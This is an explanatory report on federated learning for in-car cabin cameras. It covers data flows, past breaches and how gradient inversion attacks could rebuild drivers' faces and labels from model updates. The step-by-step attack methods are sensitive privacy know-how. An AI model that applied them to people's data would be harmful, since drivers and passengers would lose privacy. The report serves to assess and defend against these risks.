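| Training images | Cabin images for staff to label and computers to train on | Replaces them with model updates |
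| Clips after a crash or alert | Short videos, often with a time and place | None |
| Remote viewing | Live or stored video, on request | None |
| Reports to insurers or fleet managers | Derived data, such as distraction scores | None |
| Diagnostic logs | Faults, camera status, perhaps counts of warnings | None |
| Model updates | Gradients or changes in the model parameters | Creates this flow |
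| Connection records | Which car took part, when, and from which network address | Creates this flow |

Few cars will have all seven, but companies already sell products with several of them. The dashcam company Nexar advertises automatic cloud uploads of critical incidents, remote video streaming and live GPS tracking, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025). The evidence for built-in cameras is thinner. A widely shared post said the cabin camera in a 2027 Mini could allow remote monitoring, but The Daily Dot could not verify this in *Car Reviewer Notices Interior Camera in 2027 Mini Cooper* (2026). Cars also send out plenty of data unrelated to cameras. Scripps News' *Your car may be feeding data to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2026) describes tests of 21 vehicles and 30 companion apps, most of which sent personal information to large technology companies.

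Images uploaded for one purpose can also be reused for another. A carmaker could truthfully promise that no car uploads images for training while its cars upload a clip after every crash. Those clips would be very useful to engineers, particularly the ones that show a false alarm or a missed warning, so the company may be tempted to train on them. The promise does little to protect drivers unless the carmaker also restricts how it uses crash clips.

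### What goes away

The main gain is that the company no longer needs a central store of customers' faces. Such stores attract hackers and are sometimes easy to break into. 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In* reported that a hacker had accessed terabytes of Nexar video. According to CyberMaterial, the hacker found the recordings in badly secured cloud storage and claimed to have needed only two hours. One clip came from a rideshare driver's inward-facing camera and clearly showed the passengers' faces.

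If the images stay in the cars, a thief who breaks into one car gets the pictures of one household. According to a briefing by the EU's data-protection supervisor and the Spanish data-protection authority, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data (European Union, 2025). That seems right, except that cars of the same model run the same software, so a flaw that can be exploited over the internet might give an attacker access to many of them at once.

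Staff can also no longer browse the images. Police or lawyers who want images from many drivers can no longer get them with one demand to the carmaker. They would have to search each car, or get the carmaker to retrieve the images remotely.

Keeping images on the vehicle also makes them harder to reuse for other purposes. A carmaker that stores a million cabin images for drowsiness detection could use them years later to train software that recognises faces or guesses emotions. Without that store, it would have to send a new training task to the cars, which could use only the images they still held. Reuse would still be possible, though, and drivers might never notice it.

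The company would still keep a much smaller central store of footage from volunteers and paid test drivers.

### What stays in the car

A car has to keep images until it trains on them, which could take a long time, judging by Google's experience with phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model with Google's older federated system. Phones qualified when they were on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Of the 35.5 million that qualified at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none.

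If cars behaved similarly, about three quarters of them would hold images for weeks without contributing anything. The share that contributes might be higher for cars, since many park in the same place every night, or lower, since many park underground with no signal. The carmaker has to decide when a car should delete images it has not used, and a short deadline protects drivers but leaves less data for training.

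Stored images are quick to copy because a thousand of them take up only about 150 MB. The danger comes mostly from people with access to the car. Kaspersky's *Botnets on wheels* reported that many dashcams let an attacker bypass the login over Wi-Fi and download stored recordings, and that some models film the interior. Kaspersky sells security products, and a built-in camera may not have the same flaw, but the report shows that a camera without its own internet connection can still leak recordings.

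An abusive partner is a more troubling case than a thief, because the partner may have the keys, the phone app and a strong interest in who else was in the car. *On the Road to Risk*, by the US privacy group EPIC, says that connected cars pose greater risks to people targeted by domestic violence. Encrypting data stored on the device, as the EU briefing recommends, would help against a thief who removes the storage chip, but not against someone who can log in as the owner. The briefing also warns that individual owners seldom have the expertise to secure their devices.

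### Google's newer system uploads the data

Systems called "federated" no longer always keep data on the device. Daly and colleagues describe a system Google now uses to train keyboard models, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. The data goes to a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a server's processor that even the server's owner should not be able to inspect. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process the data. A separate service, also running in sealed-off processors, releases the decryption keys only to those programs.

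This greatly reduces the phone's work and lets outsiders inspect the programs, which they could not do with the server side of the old system. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them in training.

The disadvantage is that an attacker would get the training data itself if the sealed-off processor failed to keep its contents secret. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had argued for sending gradients to such processors instead, because a failure would expose less. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known security limits, but they work with keyboard text. The older advice seems safer for cabin images, since a face is harder to change than typed text after a leak. Nothing suggests that a carmaker has adopted the newer design, but one could and still call it federated learning. The rest of this analysis covers cars that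 keep their images and send updates.

### What the server operator still knows and controls

A car has to contact the server to take part in training, so the operator can log which car connected, when, and from which network address. The address often gives a rough location. If a car connects from the same home network every night and then stops for two weeks, its owner has probably taken it on holiday. In Google's older system, phones that were available more often were more likely to be chosen, so the operator would have a fuller record of people with regular habits.

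The image count that each car reports makes the record more revealing because it roughly indicates how much the driver has been driving. The rule for choosing cars can reveal more. Suppose a carmaker needs examples of drowsiness and accepts only cars that hold at least 50 images of a driver with closed eyes. The carmaker then learns, without seeing an image or reading an update, that the driver of each car that responds probably looked tired.

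Most of the server's record of cars and their movements adds little to what a carmaker knows if it already tracks its cars, as GM did. The record matters more when a supplier or cloud company runs the server, because that company might not otherwise have this information.

Engineers can reduce the record of which vehicles take part. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) proposes that devices decide at random whether to take part and send their contributions through a system that removes identifying information. The design also authenticates devices, since otherwise anyone could send false data. Google's newer system still lets the operator see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Daly and colleagues note that hiding which uploads are used would allow a stronger privacy guarantee.

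The operator's control over the software is a bigger problem. *Enhancing Privacy via Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2020) concludes that letting one server run every stage of a round leaves users with little or no control. A carmaker can also update the car's software remotely. An update that made the car upload images would end the protection, and a driver would have trouble noticing.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a carmaker keeps its privacy promises. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a paper from Google, federated systems offered little means of verifying what the server does, and even checking the device can be difficult. Phone owners could inspect the software on the device in Google's older system, but only "with substantial effort", and few drivers could do the same with a car's computer. Federated learning therefore protects drivers from outsiders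 who would have broken into a carmaker's image store, and it limits what the carmaker itself can learn if it keeps its promises, but it offers much less protection if the carmaker changes its mind.

### Would it have prevented past incidents?

The table also includes Honda, which, like GM, shared driving scores with data brokers, some of which sold them to insurers, according to Ismail's *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn’t Far Behind* (The Drive, 2026). Another entry is a lawsuit by an ambulance worker who lost her job for disabling cameras that she says secretly recorded patients, according to Carscoops' *EMT Fired For Disabling Ambulance Cameras She Says Secretly Recorded Patients, Sues* (2026).

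| Incident | Data involved | Would federated training have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla staff shared customers' recordings, 2019–2022 | Images collected for training | Mostly, if the cars could label their own images |
| GM and Honda shared driving data with brokers | Derived data | No |
| A hacker reached Nexar's video store, 2025 | Recordings kept for customers and for sale | No |
| Truck driver sued Samsara over an alleged face scan | Face geometry | No; training in the truck also processes the face |
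| Lytx camera filmed a driver in an Audi loaner, 2026 | Video and sound kept for monitoring | No |
| Ambulance cameras allegedly recorded patients | Recordings made by an employer | No |

Tesla is the only case where federated training would have made much difference. Markey and Blumenthal noted that Tesla's privacy policy limited recordings to 30 seconds, but that was long enough for staff to see into people's homes. If the images had stayed in the cars, staff would have had no collection to share. That benefit depends on labelling, though, because a car that did not recognise a garden hose could not have labelled one itself.

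The Nexar case is less clear than the table suggests. Training in the cars could have prevented this kind of breach at a company that kept video only to train its software, but Nexar also offered customers cloud storage and sold access to images, so it would have needed to store footage centrally anyway. In the Audi case, Carscoops reported that the unit had microphones as well as cameras, and federated training of a gaze model would not have stopped the unit from recording the driver's calls.

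These six cases are the ones that became public, and several are only allegations, so one in six can't be used as an estimate of how often federated learning helps. The cases do show that companies have usually got into trouble over data they wanted for something other than training.

### What can still leak from the training

Even if the carmaker keeps every promise, deletes images on time and uploads no clips, the updates and the finished model still depend on the drivers' images. An attacker may be able to use the updates and the model to learn about those drivers in three ways.

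1. Reconstruction, which researchers also call *gradient inversion*, means working backwards from a model update to the images that produced it. If it succeeds, the attacker sees a picture of the driver that the car never sent.
2. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given image, or a given person's images, helped train the model. For a model trained on millions of ordinary drivers, this reveals little beyond the fact that the person drove a car in the scheme. If the carmaker trained a model only on people with a sleep disorder, it would reveal a diagnosis.
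3. *Property inference* means learning a trait of the training data that the model was not meant to reveal, such as who is in the images, whether the driver wears glasses or whether two people share the car.

The server operator can try all three attacks on each car's update unless something hides the individual updates. Other cars and people who hold the finished model have only the combined result, which makes reconstruction much harder but leaves membership inference possible. The European Union briefing describes reconstruction as complicated and likely to recover only a fraction of the training data, but it warns companies not to assume that updates and models are anonymous. Deleting the images after training does not prevent these attacks, because the update has already left the car.

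## How can an image be reconstructed from a model update?

A server operator who wants to see a driver's face can use the model parameters sent to the car and the update the car returned. If the car took one training step, the update is either the gradient or the gradient multiplied by a step size the operator knows. In the simplest kind of network, a single division recovers the image from the gradient. Networks built for camera images are harder to reverse, so the operator usually has to search for an image that would produce the same gradient.

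### The exact case

In a *fully connected layer*, every output depends on every input. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the *bias*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The weights w and the bias b are model parameters, so each has an entry in the gradient. The car first calculates how fast the error would rise if z rose slightly, which is called the *error signal*, δ. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient entry for w₁ is δx₁. Raising b raises z by the same amount, so the entry for b is δ. Dividing each weight's entry by the entry for b therefore gives the corresponding input.

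If the input is three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the error signal is −0.4, then the weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5).

Phong and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker can compute the input to very simple networks from the gradient. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved that the input to any fully connected layer can be computed this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The attacker needs only one output of that layer whose error signal is not zero.

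### What averaging does

Cars normally average the gradients of several images, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient no longer recovers any single image. If a second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), has an error signal of −0.2, its weight gradient is (−0.16, −0.02, −0.06). Averaged over the two images, the weight gradient is (−0.12, −0.19, −0.13) and the bias gradient is −0.3, so the ratio is (0.4, 0.633, 0.433). This is a blend of the two images in which the first has twice the weight because its error signal was twice as large, so two faces would appear superimposed.

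But a layer has many outputs, and each blends the images in different proportions. If a second output had error signals of 0.1 and 0.3 for the same two images, its ratio would be (0.65, 0.3, 0.35). Both blends lie on the straight line through the two original images, and the attacker has to work out where on that line the originals are. *GUIDE* (2025) describes the cocktail party attack, which treats this like separating voices in a recording of a crowded room. The attack looks for the set of signals that are statistically most independent of each other.

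That assumption suits a batch of unrelated photographs but poorly fits images from a car, because consecutive images of one driver in one seat are nearly identical. However, a blend of 20 such images may still look a lot like the driver.

### Searching for an image that fits

Image networks usually start with *convolutional* layers rather than a fully connected one. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same few weights at every position, so the gradient for each weight adds up contributions from the whole image, even when there is only one image. The fully connected layer usually comes last, and dividing its gradients returns the features that reached it, such as the 512 numbers per image in ResNet-18, rather than the image itself. A malicious server could get around this by putting a fully connected layer first.

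Some attacks work backwards through the convolutional layers with formulas. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, did so for single images and small batches. Formula-based methods tend to struggle with deep networks, however, because an error in one layer carries over into the next. Most attacks on deep networks use *gradient matching* instead:

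1. The attacker works out the label of the image, such as "eyes closed".
2. The attacker fills an image with random noise.
3. Using the same model parameters the car had, the attacker computes the gradient this image would have produced.
4. The attacker measures how far that gradient is from the one the car sent.
5. For every pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it brighter or darker would shrink the gap, and changes it slightly in that direction.
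6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5, often thousands of times.

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters, while gradient matching holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. Geiping and colleagues wrote the goal as finding the image x that minimises

1 − (g(x) · g\*) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g\*‖) + α TV(x)

where g\* is the gradient from the car and g(x) is the gradient of the guess. The first part, 1 minus the fraction, is the *cosine distance*, which compares only the directions of the two gradients. If the car sent (3, 4) and the guess produces (6, 8), the directions are the same and the distance is 0. If the guess produces (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Geiping and colleagues argued that a gradient's length mostly shows how well the model already handles the image, while its direction carries information about the content.

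The last part, TV, is the *total variation*, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ. In the version that squares the differences, a smooth row of pixels with values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.01, while a noisy row of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 1.13. Real photographs are mostly smooth, so this term steers the search away from noisy images. The number α sets the weight of this term.

Two different images can produce the same gradient, even when the gradient has far more entries than the image has pixels. A compact network has over two million gradient entries and a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 50,176 unknown values, but many of the entries repeat the same information. The gradient is also close to zero if the model already labels the image almost perfectly, which leaves little for a reconstruction to match.

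The search can recover only the network's input. If the car's software first crops the frame to the driver's eyes, as the drowsiness detector by Guettas and colleagues does, the attacker can at best reconstruct the eyes, and the gradient contains no information about a passenger in the back seat.

When a car takes many local steps, the attacker imitates its local training on the guessed image and compares the resulting parameter changes with those in the car's update. Geiping and colleagues recovered a single small picture this way after 100 local steps. However, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that realistic local training is itself a good defence against gradient matching.

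### From thumbnails to batches of photographs

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced gradient matching for deep networks. Geiping and colleagues extended it to realistic networks in 2020, and *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended it to batches of full-size photographs.

| Study | Image size in pixels | Images per gradient | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
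| Zhu and colleagues | About 32 × 32 | 1 to 8 | Untrained and modified to make matching easier |
| Geiping and colleagues | 224 × 224 | 1 | Trained ResNet-152 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 100 | ResNet-32 |
| Yin and colleagues | 224 × 224 | 8 to 48 | Trained ResNet-50 |

Zhu and colleagues reconstructed nearly perfect images of digits, objects and faces, though faces took longer than digits. Their setup made reconstruction easier because they replaced the network's usual activation function, ReLU, with a smooth one and used random parameters, as at the start of training.

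Geiping and colleagues dropped both conditions and found that how much leaked depended heavily on the image. Their reconstructions of two photographs of a tench, a fish, were clear, while that of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Most images reconstructed from the batch of 100 were unrecognisable, but the researchers showed five in which a viewer could still make out the object. Averaging over a batch therefore does not protect every image equally.

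They also tested which parts of their method mattered, using PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as the pixels get closer to the original. On small pictures, the full method scored 20.1. Replacing the cosine distance between gradients with the squared difference lowered the score to 15.1, while removing the smoothness term lowered it only to 20.0. But in tests by Yin and colleagues, the squared difference worked better than the cosine distance. Which distance works best probably depends on the network and on the other terms in the search.

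Yin and colleagues also found that repeated searches put the same object in slightly different places, so they ran eight searches from different random noise and pulled them towards their shared average. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it resembled its own original more than any other picture in the dataset. About 28% succeeded for batches of 48, and that share nearly doubled when they chose pictures with unusually large gradients. In a car, large gradients would tend to come from images the model gets wrong, such as those behind false alarms, and these are the images a carmaker most wants to train on.

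Larger batches and larger images make the search harder. Guo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error, and one term in it grows with the square root of the number of images and of the number of pixels. Going from one image to 16 would quadruple that term. The derivation assumes that the search has a single best answer and a smooth path to it, which deep networks do not generally provide, so the formula is only a rough guide.

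### Reading the labels

An attacker can often read an image's label directly from the gradient, without a search. The last layer has one output for each label. With the usual error formula, the error signal for each output is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is the correct one. For example, if the model gives 0.7 to "road", 0.2 to "centre screen" and 0.1 to "phone", and the correct label is "centre screen", the error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct label has a negative signal, and the attacker can see this because the error signals are the bias gradients of the last layer. If the layer has no biases, its weight gradients have the same signs as long as the features entering the layer are not negative, which is the case after ReLU.

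In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found this rule and used it to identify the label correctly for every image they tried. The earlier method, which guessed the label and image together, identified between 79% and 90% of labels correctly. Yin and colleagues extended the rule to batches by picking the labels with the most negative entries. On their training photographs, this was 99.6% accurate for batches of 8 and 97.9% for batches of 96. These results relied on batches in which no label appeared twice, drawn from a dataset with 1,000 labels.

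A driver-monitoring system may have ten labels or only two, so a batch of 20 images must repeat some labels. The attacker can still estimate how many images carry each label, because each label's entry in the bias gradient is its average predicted probability minus its share of the batch. If the entry for "eyes closed" is −0.4 and the model gives that label an average probability of 0.1, then ten of the 20 images are labeled "eyes closed". The attacker doesn't know the average probability exactly but can estimate it by running the model on other footage.

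This may be the most practical leak for drivers, since the labels alone can suggest that somebody was driving while tired.

### Normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the values passing through them using the batch's average and spread. If the attacker has these statistics for the images the car trained on, the search can compare them with those of each guess, layer by layer, and reject guesses that do not match.

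Some training schemes have each participant send the exact statistics of its batch along with the gradient. Yin and colleagues relied mainly on these statistics to reconstruct images. With eight photographs per batch, their reconstructions scored 12.9 decibels using the exact statistics and 11.2 using the general averages stored in the model, which any recipient of the model can read. A carmaker can design its cars not to send the exact statistics, which would not burden the driver but might reduce accuracy.

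### Faces from a generator

Smoothness is a weak description of what a photograph looks like, and a face is much more predictable than that. A *generator* is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. After training on many photographs of faces, it produces a realistic face from almost any code. The attacker can then search for the code instead of the pixels:

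find the code z that minimises the distance between g(G(z)) and g\*

where G(z) is the face the generator makes from z. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, while the code for StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, has at most 8,192. The search is smaller, and every guess along the way is a face.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, added a second stage. After finding the best code, they adjusted the generator's parameters so that it could produce details it had not learned. On batches of four general photographs, plain matching scored 13.8 decibels. Adding exact normalisation statistics raised this to 15.5, adding the generator raised it to 15.6, and adding both raised it to 16.3. With the generator, batches of 32 gave about the same quality as batches of four did with plain matching. They expected a larger gain for faces,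 which vary less than general photographs.

A generator works better when its training images resemble the ones it has to reconstruct. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GI-PIP*, trained a generator on pictures of five kinds of animal and ran this two-stage attack on other pictures. It scored 16.4 decibels on the same kinds of animal and 9.4 on trucks. Public collections of faces are mostly colour portraits, while a cabin camera takes greyscale infrared frames, usually from below, so a generator trained on portraits would probably do worse on drivers. A carmaker has better training images because it already holds footage of test drivers and volunteers from the same camera in the same position. Jeon and colleagues also showed that a server can train a generator from the gradients alone. They used reports from 200 simulated participants over four rounds, and tested only faces of 32 by 32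 pixels.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step and can now produce very convincing faces. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack for batches in which every image shows the same person, as happens in a car. The attack looks for one representative face whose slightly altered copies would together produce the observed gradient, rather than trying to recover 30 separate pictures. It was tested on an untrained network with images of 50 people from a collection of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each attack took about 23 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, targeting a single driver would take little computing, but attacking one update from each of 100,000 cars would take nearly 40,000 hours of processor time.

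The reconstructions always contained a face that detection software could find. But when software that estimates gender and race was run on them, it gave the correct gender for 71% of people and the correct race for only 29%. On the original photographs, it was right 94% and 89% of the time. In a smaller test with batches of 100 images from seven celebrities, the race was right for six of them and the gender for four.

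The attack can return a sharp, believable picture of somebody who was never in the car, because the gradient supplies only some of the face and the generator makes up the rest. The picture doesn't show which parts are made up. Li and colleagues found that the diffusion model was "prone to hallucinate" in the last stage of the search, when it added fine detail, and that stopping earlier might preserve personal traits better but make the image look worse. Guo and colleagues concluded that searching a generator's codes recovers the general content of an image but not the original. DFLeak, described in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds detail from face-restoration software during the matching, which could cause the same problem.

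Invented details in a reconstruction change the risk to drivers but don't remove it. People are more likely to trust a sharp reconstruction than a blurred one, which is obviously unreliable. An insurer or investigator who treated a sharp reconstruction as a photograph could accuse the wrong person. An attacker could partly check the result by running the search several times from different noise, since features determined by the gradient should appear every time and invented ones should vary.

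### How close is a reconstruction?

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by comparing it with the original, using three measures.

PSNR, the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, compares the two images pixel by pixel. It is 20 × log₁₀(M/√E), where M is the highest possible pixel value and E is the average squared difference between matching pixels. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.1, the score is 20 decibels. In *GI-SMN*, Qian, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat any score above 30 as excellent. Yin and colleagues' score of 12.9 corresponds to a typical error of 0.23, nearly a quarter of the range from black to white.

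SSIM, the *structural similarity index*, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. LPIPS, *learned perceptual image patch similarity*, passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the features the network computes. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike.

None of these scores shows whether anyone could recognise the person. Suppose a copy of a 224 by 224 image is perfect except that the eyes are open instead of closed, which leaves 400 pixels each off by 0.5. Its PSNR is 27 decibels, far above any of the batch results, even though it gets the one fact that mattered to the driver wrong. Recognisable images can also score poorly. Li and colleagues found that two real photographs of the same person scored 3.8 on average, while badly distorted reconstructions of that person's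 photographs scored 5.3 when each was paired with its closest original. Geiping and colleagues noticed that pictures recovered from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one despite lower scores.

*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) compared such measures with human judgement. Five people looked at each reconstruction. For general photographs they tried to name the object, and for faces they said whether the reconstruction and the original showed the same person. In a test on small general photographs, the researchers ranked 14 networks by how much each leaked, first according to the human viewers and then according to each measure. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. For any two networks, the SSIM ranking matched the human order roughly 65% of the time and the LPIPS ranking about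 70%, compared with 50% by chance. A defence that scores better on these measures may therefore protect people less than one that scores worse.

A more useful test for cabin images would run face-recognition software on the reconstruction and count how often it picked the right person from a list. Li and colleagues took a similar approach, measuring facial similarity, which was 0.57 for their reconstructions and 0.71 between original photographs of the same person. They gave no figure for photographs of two different people, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.57 reflects the actual person. The length of the list also matters, because a server operator who knows which car sent an update may only need to tell apart two people in one household, and a picture too poor to identify a stranger could be good enough for that.

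## How well does reconstruction work under realistic training conditions?

The clearest reconstructions come from conditions that suit the attacker, such as a single image, one training step and a barely trained network. A car in a real scheme would average gradients over dozens of images at a time and take many training steps before sending an update. Several groups have tested the attacks under more realistic conditions and agree that reconstruction gets harder, but they disagree about whether it becomes impractical.

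### One image, one step, and mostly noise

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most sceptical results. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software and would benefit if customers thought the method safe. The team worries that exaggerated fears stop useful projects, as in a Swedish healthcare pilot that ended after a review by the privacy regulator.

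Their tests nevertheless favour the attacker in most respects. The server is honest-but-curious, and in all but two experiments it receives the gradient of a single image after a single step. It also knows the correct label. For the test on large photographs, the researchers tried five candidates, kept the one that leaked most, and attacked each network 30 times with tuned settings. An attack that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed when training uses 32 images and many steps.

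Their attack uses gradient matching with a preference for smooth images, but it lacks an important aid, a *learned prior*, meaning a generator or other model trained on similar pictures. They say their conclusions do not extend to attacks that have one. A carmaker could build such a model from its footage of test drivers.

### Small design choices that decide the outcome

The experiment with the largest batches tested two versions of ResNet18, a common image network, with batches of 16 small images. The versions have the same depth, width and capacity, but one normalises values before each convolution and the other afterwards. The attack recovered recognisable content from the first version and nothing meaningful from the second.

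The result also depended on how the normalisation layers behaved during training. Batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch in *training mode* and fixed averages stored in the model in *inference mode*. When the researchers switched the resistant ResNet18 to inference mode, it became vulnerable. They attribute its earlier resistance to the rescaling in training mode, which depends on the image the attacker is looking for and so makes the search much harder.

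They also found a leak in the stored averages. A car that trains in training mode usually updates these by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the batch's value. If the stored average was 0.50 and the car returns 0.53, the server can compute 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80, the average of the car's batch. This calculation is exact only after a single local step. A carmaker that wants to keep batch statistics private therefore has to stop the cars from sending the updated averages too. On the vulnerable ResNet18, using this calculation raised the SSIM score from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low, and the researchers judged success mainly by looking at the pictures.

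Reconstruction worked less well on object detectors, which find things in a picture and draw a box around them, much as the first stage of a driver-monitoring system finds the face. Valadi and colleagues attacked three detectors, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, using everyday photographs. In training mode, every attack produced noise or a faint wash of colour.

### The feasibility probe

An attack may fail because the gradient doesn't contain the image or because the search doesn't find it. To tell these cases apart, Valadi and colleagues devised a *feasibility probe*, which only a tester who already has the true image can run.

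The probe moves in a straight line from random noise to the true image, so that halfway along, every pixel is the average of its noise value and its true value. At regular points, the tester measures how much a small step towards the true image reduces the mismatch between the gradients, then tries ten random steps of the same length. If any random step reduces the mismatch more, an attacker following the steepest improvement at that point would head the wrong way. The score is the share of points, over ten different noise images, where this happens. A score near 0 means the search gets a clear signal, and a score near 1 means it gets none.

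| Detector | Score in training mode | Score in inference mode | What the full attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Noise in training mode, faint visible structure in inference mode |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Noise in both |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Noise in both |

In training mode, moving towards the true image increased the mismatch at 52% of points for YOLOv8-nano, 36% for RetinaNet and 47% for DETR. DETR's score is the same in both modes because its normalisation does not change.

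In the YOLOv8-nano test, the mismatch varied by only about one ten-billionth along the whole path, so the attack returned a uniform image in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. A tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the network was safe. The researchers attacked the network with its initial random parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about a trained one.

A low probe score does not guarantee that an attack will work. On 32 by 32 pixel pictures, the networks ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.09 and 0.01 and still resisted the attack. On 224 by 224 pixel photographs, the probe scored 0 for every network, including those that resisted, so it was no use at that size. A carmaker could use the probe to rule out some designs with little effort, but not to certify one.

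### Large photographs

On those larger photographs, Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern networks, again with one image per update. Only Swin-T, which processes an image in patches, produced a recognisable image, with coarse shapes and roughly the right colours. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T and from SwinV2-T, the successor to Swin-T, showed traces of colour, while those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost pure noise. With two images per update, the Swin-T reconstruction was also noise.

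This is good evidence that an ordinary gradient-matching attack rarely works on networks of this kind. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because the researchers used one photograph per setting and chose it by attacking Swin-T. SwinV2-T also leaked fully once they adapted it to small images. They warn that small convolutional networks with low-resolution inputs, common in medical imaging, resemble the designs they found vulnerable. Some driver-monitoring networks also fit that description.

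### An attack that copes with ordinary batches

*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a stronger search. Its attack, FedLeak, also assumes an honest-but-curious server and uses no generator. FedLeak changes gradient matching in two main ways. It matches only the largest half of the gradient entries, because the small ones add mostly noise. It also computes each correction partly from a point slightly further along the search path, which shortens the step when it would overshoot.

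They argue that earlier attacks failed because their search methods could not solve the matching problem, not because many wrong images fit the gradient. In a test on a small network, an earlier attack ended with a gradient mismatch of 0.15 to 0.2, while the true image with visible noise added had a mismatch below 0.1. The attack had therefore failed to find an image that matched the gradient.

The realistic settings came from a review of published federated learning projects, many of them medical, in which batches usually held 16 to 64 images. Cars or other participants typically took either one training step or one full pass through their data. The main tests used ResNet10, a small network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

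With one local step, FedLeak scored 20.1 decibels on ImageNet photographs in batches of 16, and 19.0 in batches of 64. An earlier attack that relied on a trained model of such images scored 16.3 and 13.0. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, which have finer detail, FedLeak scored 18.4 in batches of 16. Its score fell to 15.6 after four local steps and 13.6 after 12. Three volunteers compared reconstructions from the 12-step setting with the originals and judged that about 20% showed the same content, compared with 0.35% for the earlier attack.

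An attack took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and most of the recognisable content appeared in about the first two minutes. The computing required would therefore not stop a server operator who wanted to reconstruct images of a particular driver.

The disagreement is partly about the networks. Valadi and colleagues think the gradients of modern networks often lack the information needed to recover the image. To test this, they started the attack from the true image mixed with noise. For three of five networks, the result was no better than the starting point, so the gradient had contributed little. But they did not run FedLeak, and Fan and colleagues mostly tested older convolutional designs. The two studies come closest to overlapping on ViT-type networks, where FedLeak scored 15.6 decibels with 32 images, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from a single image.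 Until somebody runs FedLeak on the networks that resisted the ordinary attack, a failed attack should count as weaker evidence of safety than a successful one does of danger.

The attacks are also still improving. Zhu, Yang and colleagues found in *Cracking Federated Privacy* that existing attacks are sensitive to how a network's parameters are initialized and often produce coarse images. They traced the sensitivity mainly to changes in how many gradient entries are zero, and designed an attack to cope with it.

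### What makes reconstruction harder

Two other papers, both titled *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), survey the whole field. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) also ran experiments, and judged the attacks to be "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) classified attacks by what the attacker knows and can do, and also classified defences and ways of measuring success. According to Valadi and colleagues, the latter found that newer attacks still rely on gradient matching and differ mainly in their assumptions about the attacker. This fits the experiments, where giving the attacker a little extra knowledge often matters more than using a cleverer formula.

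The table compares the findings of the three teams that varied the training conditions one at a time.

| Change in conditions | Guo and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More local training | Much harder | Much harder | Harder |
| Larger batch | Harder | Harder | Slightly harder |
| Higher resolution | Harder | Harder | No separate test |
| Network already trained | Harder | Very hard after the early rounds | Slightly harder |
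| Larger network | Harder | Depends on the layers | Slightly easier |
| Repeated labels in a batch | Harder | No test | Slightly easier |

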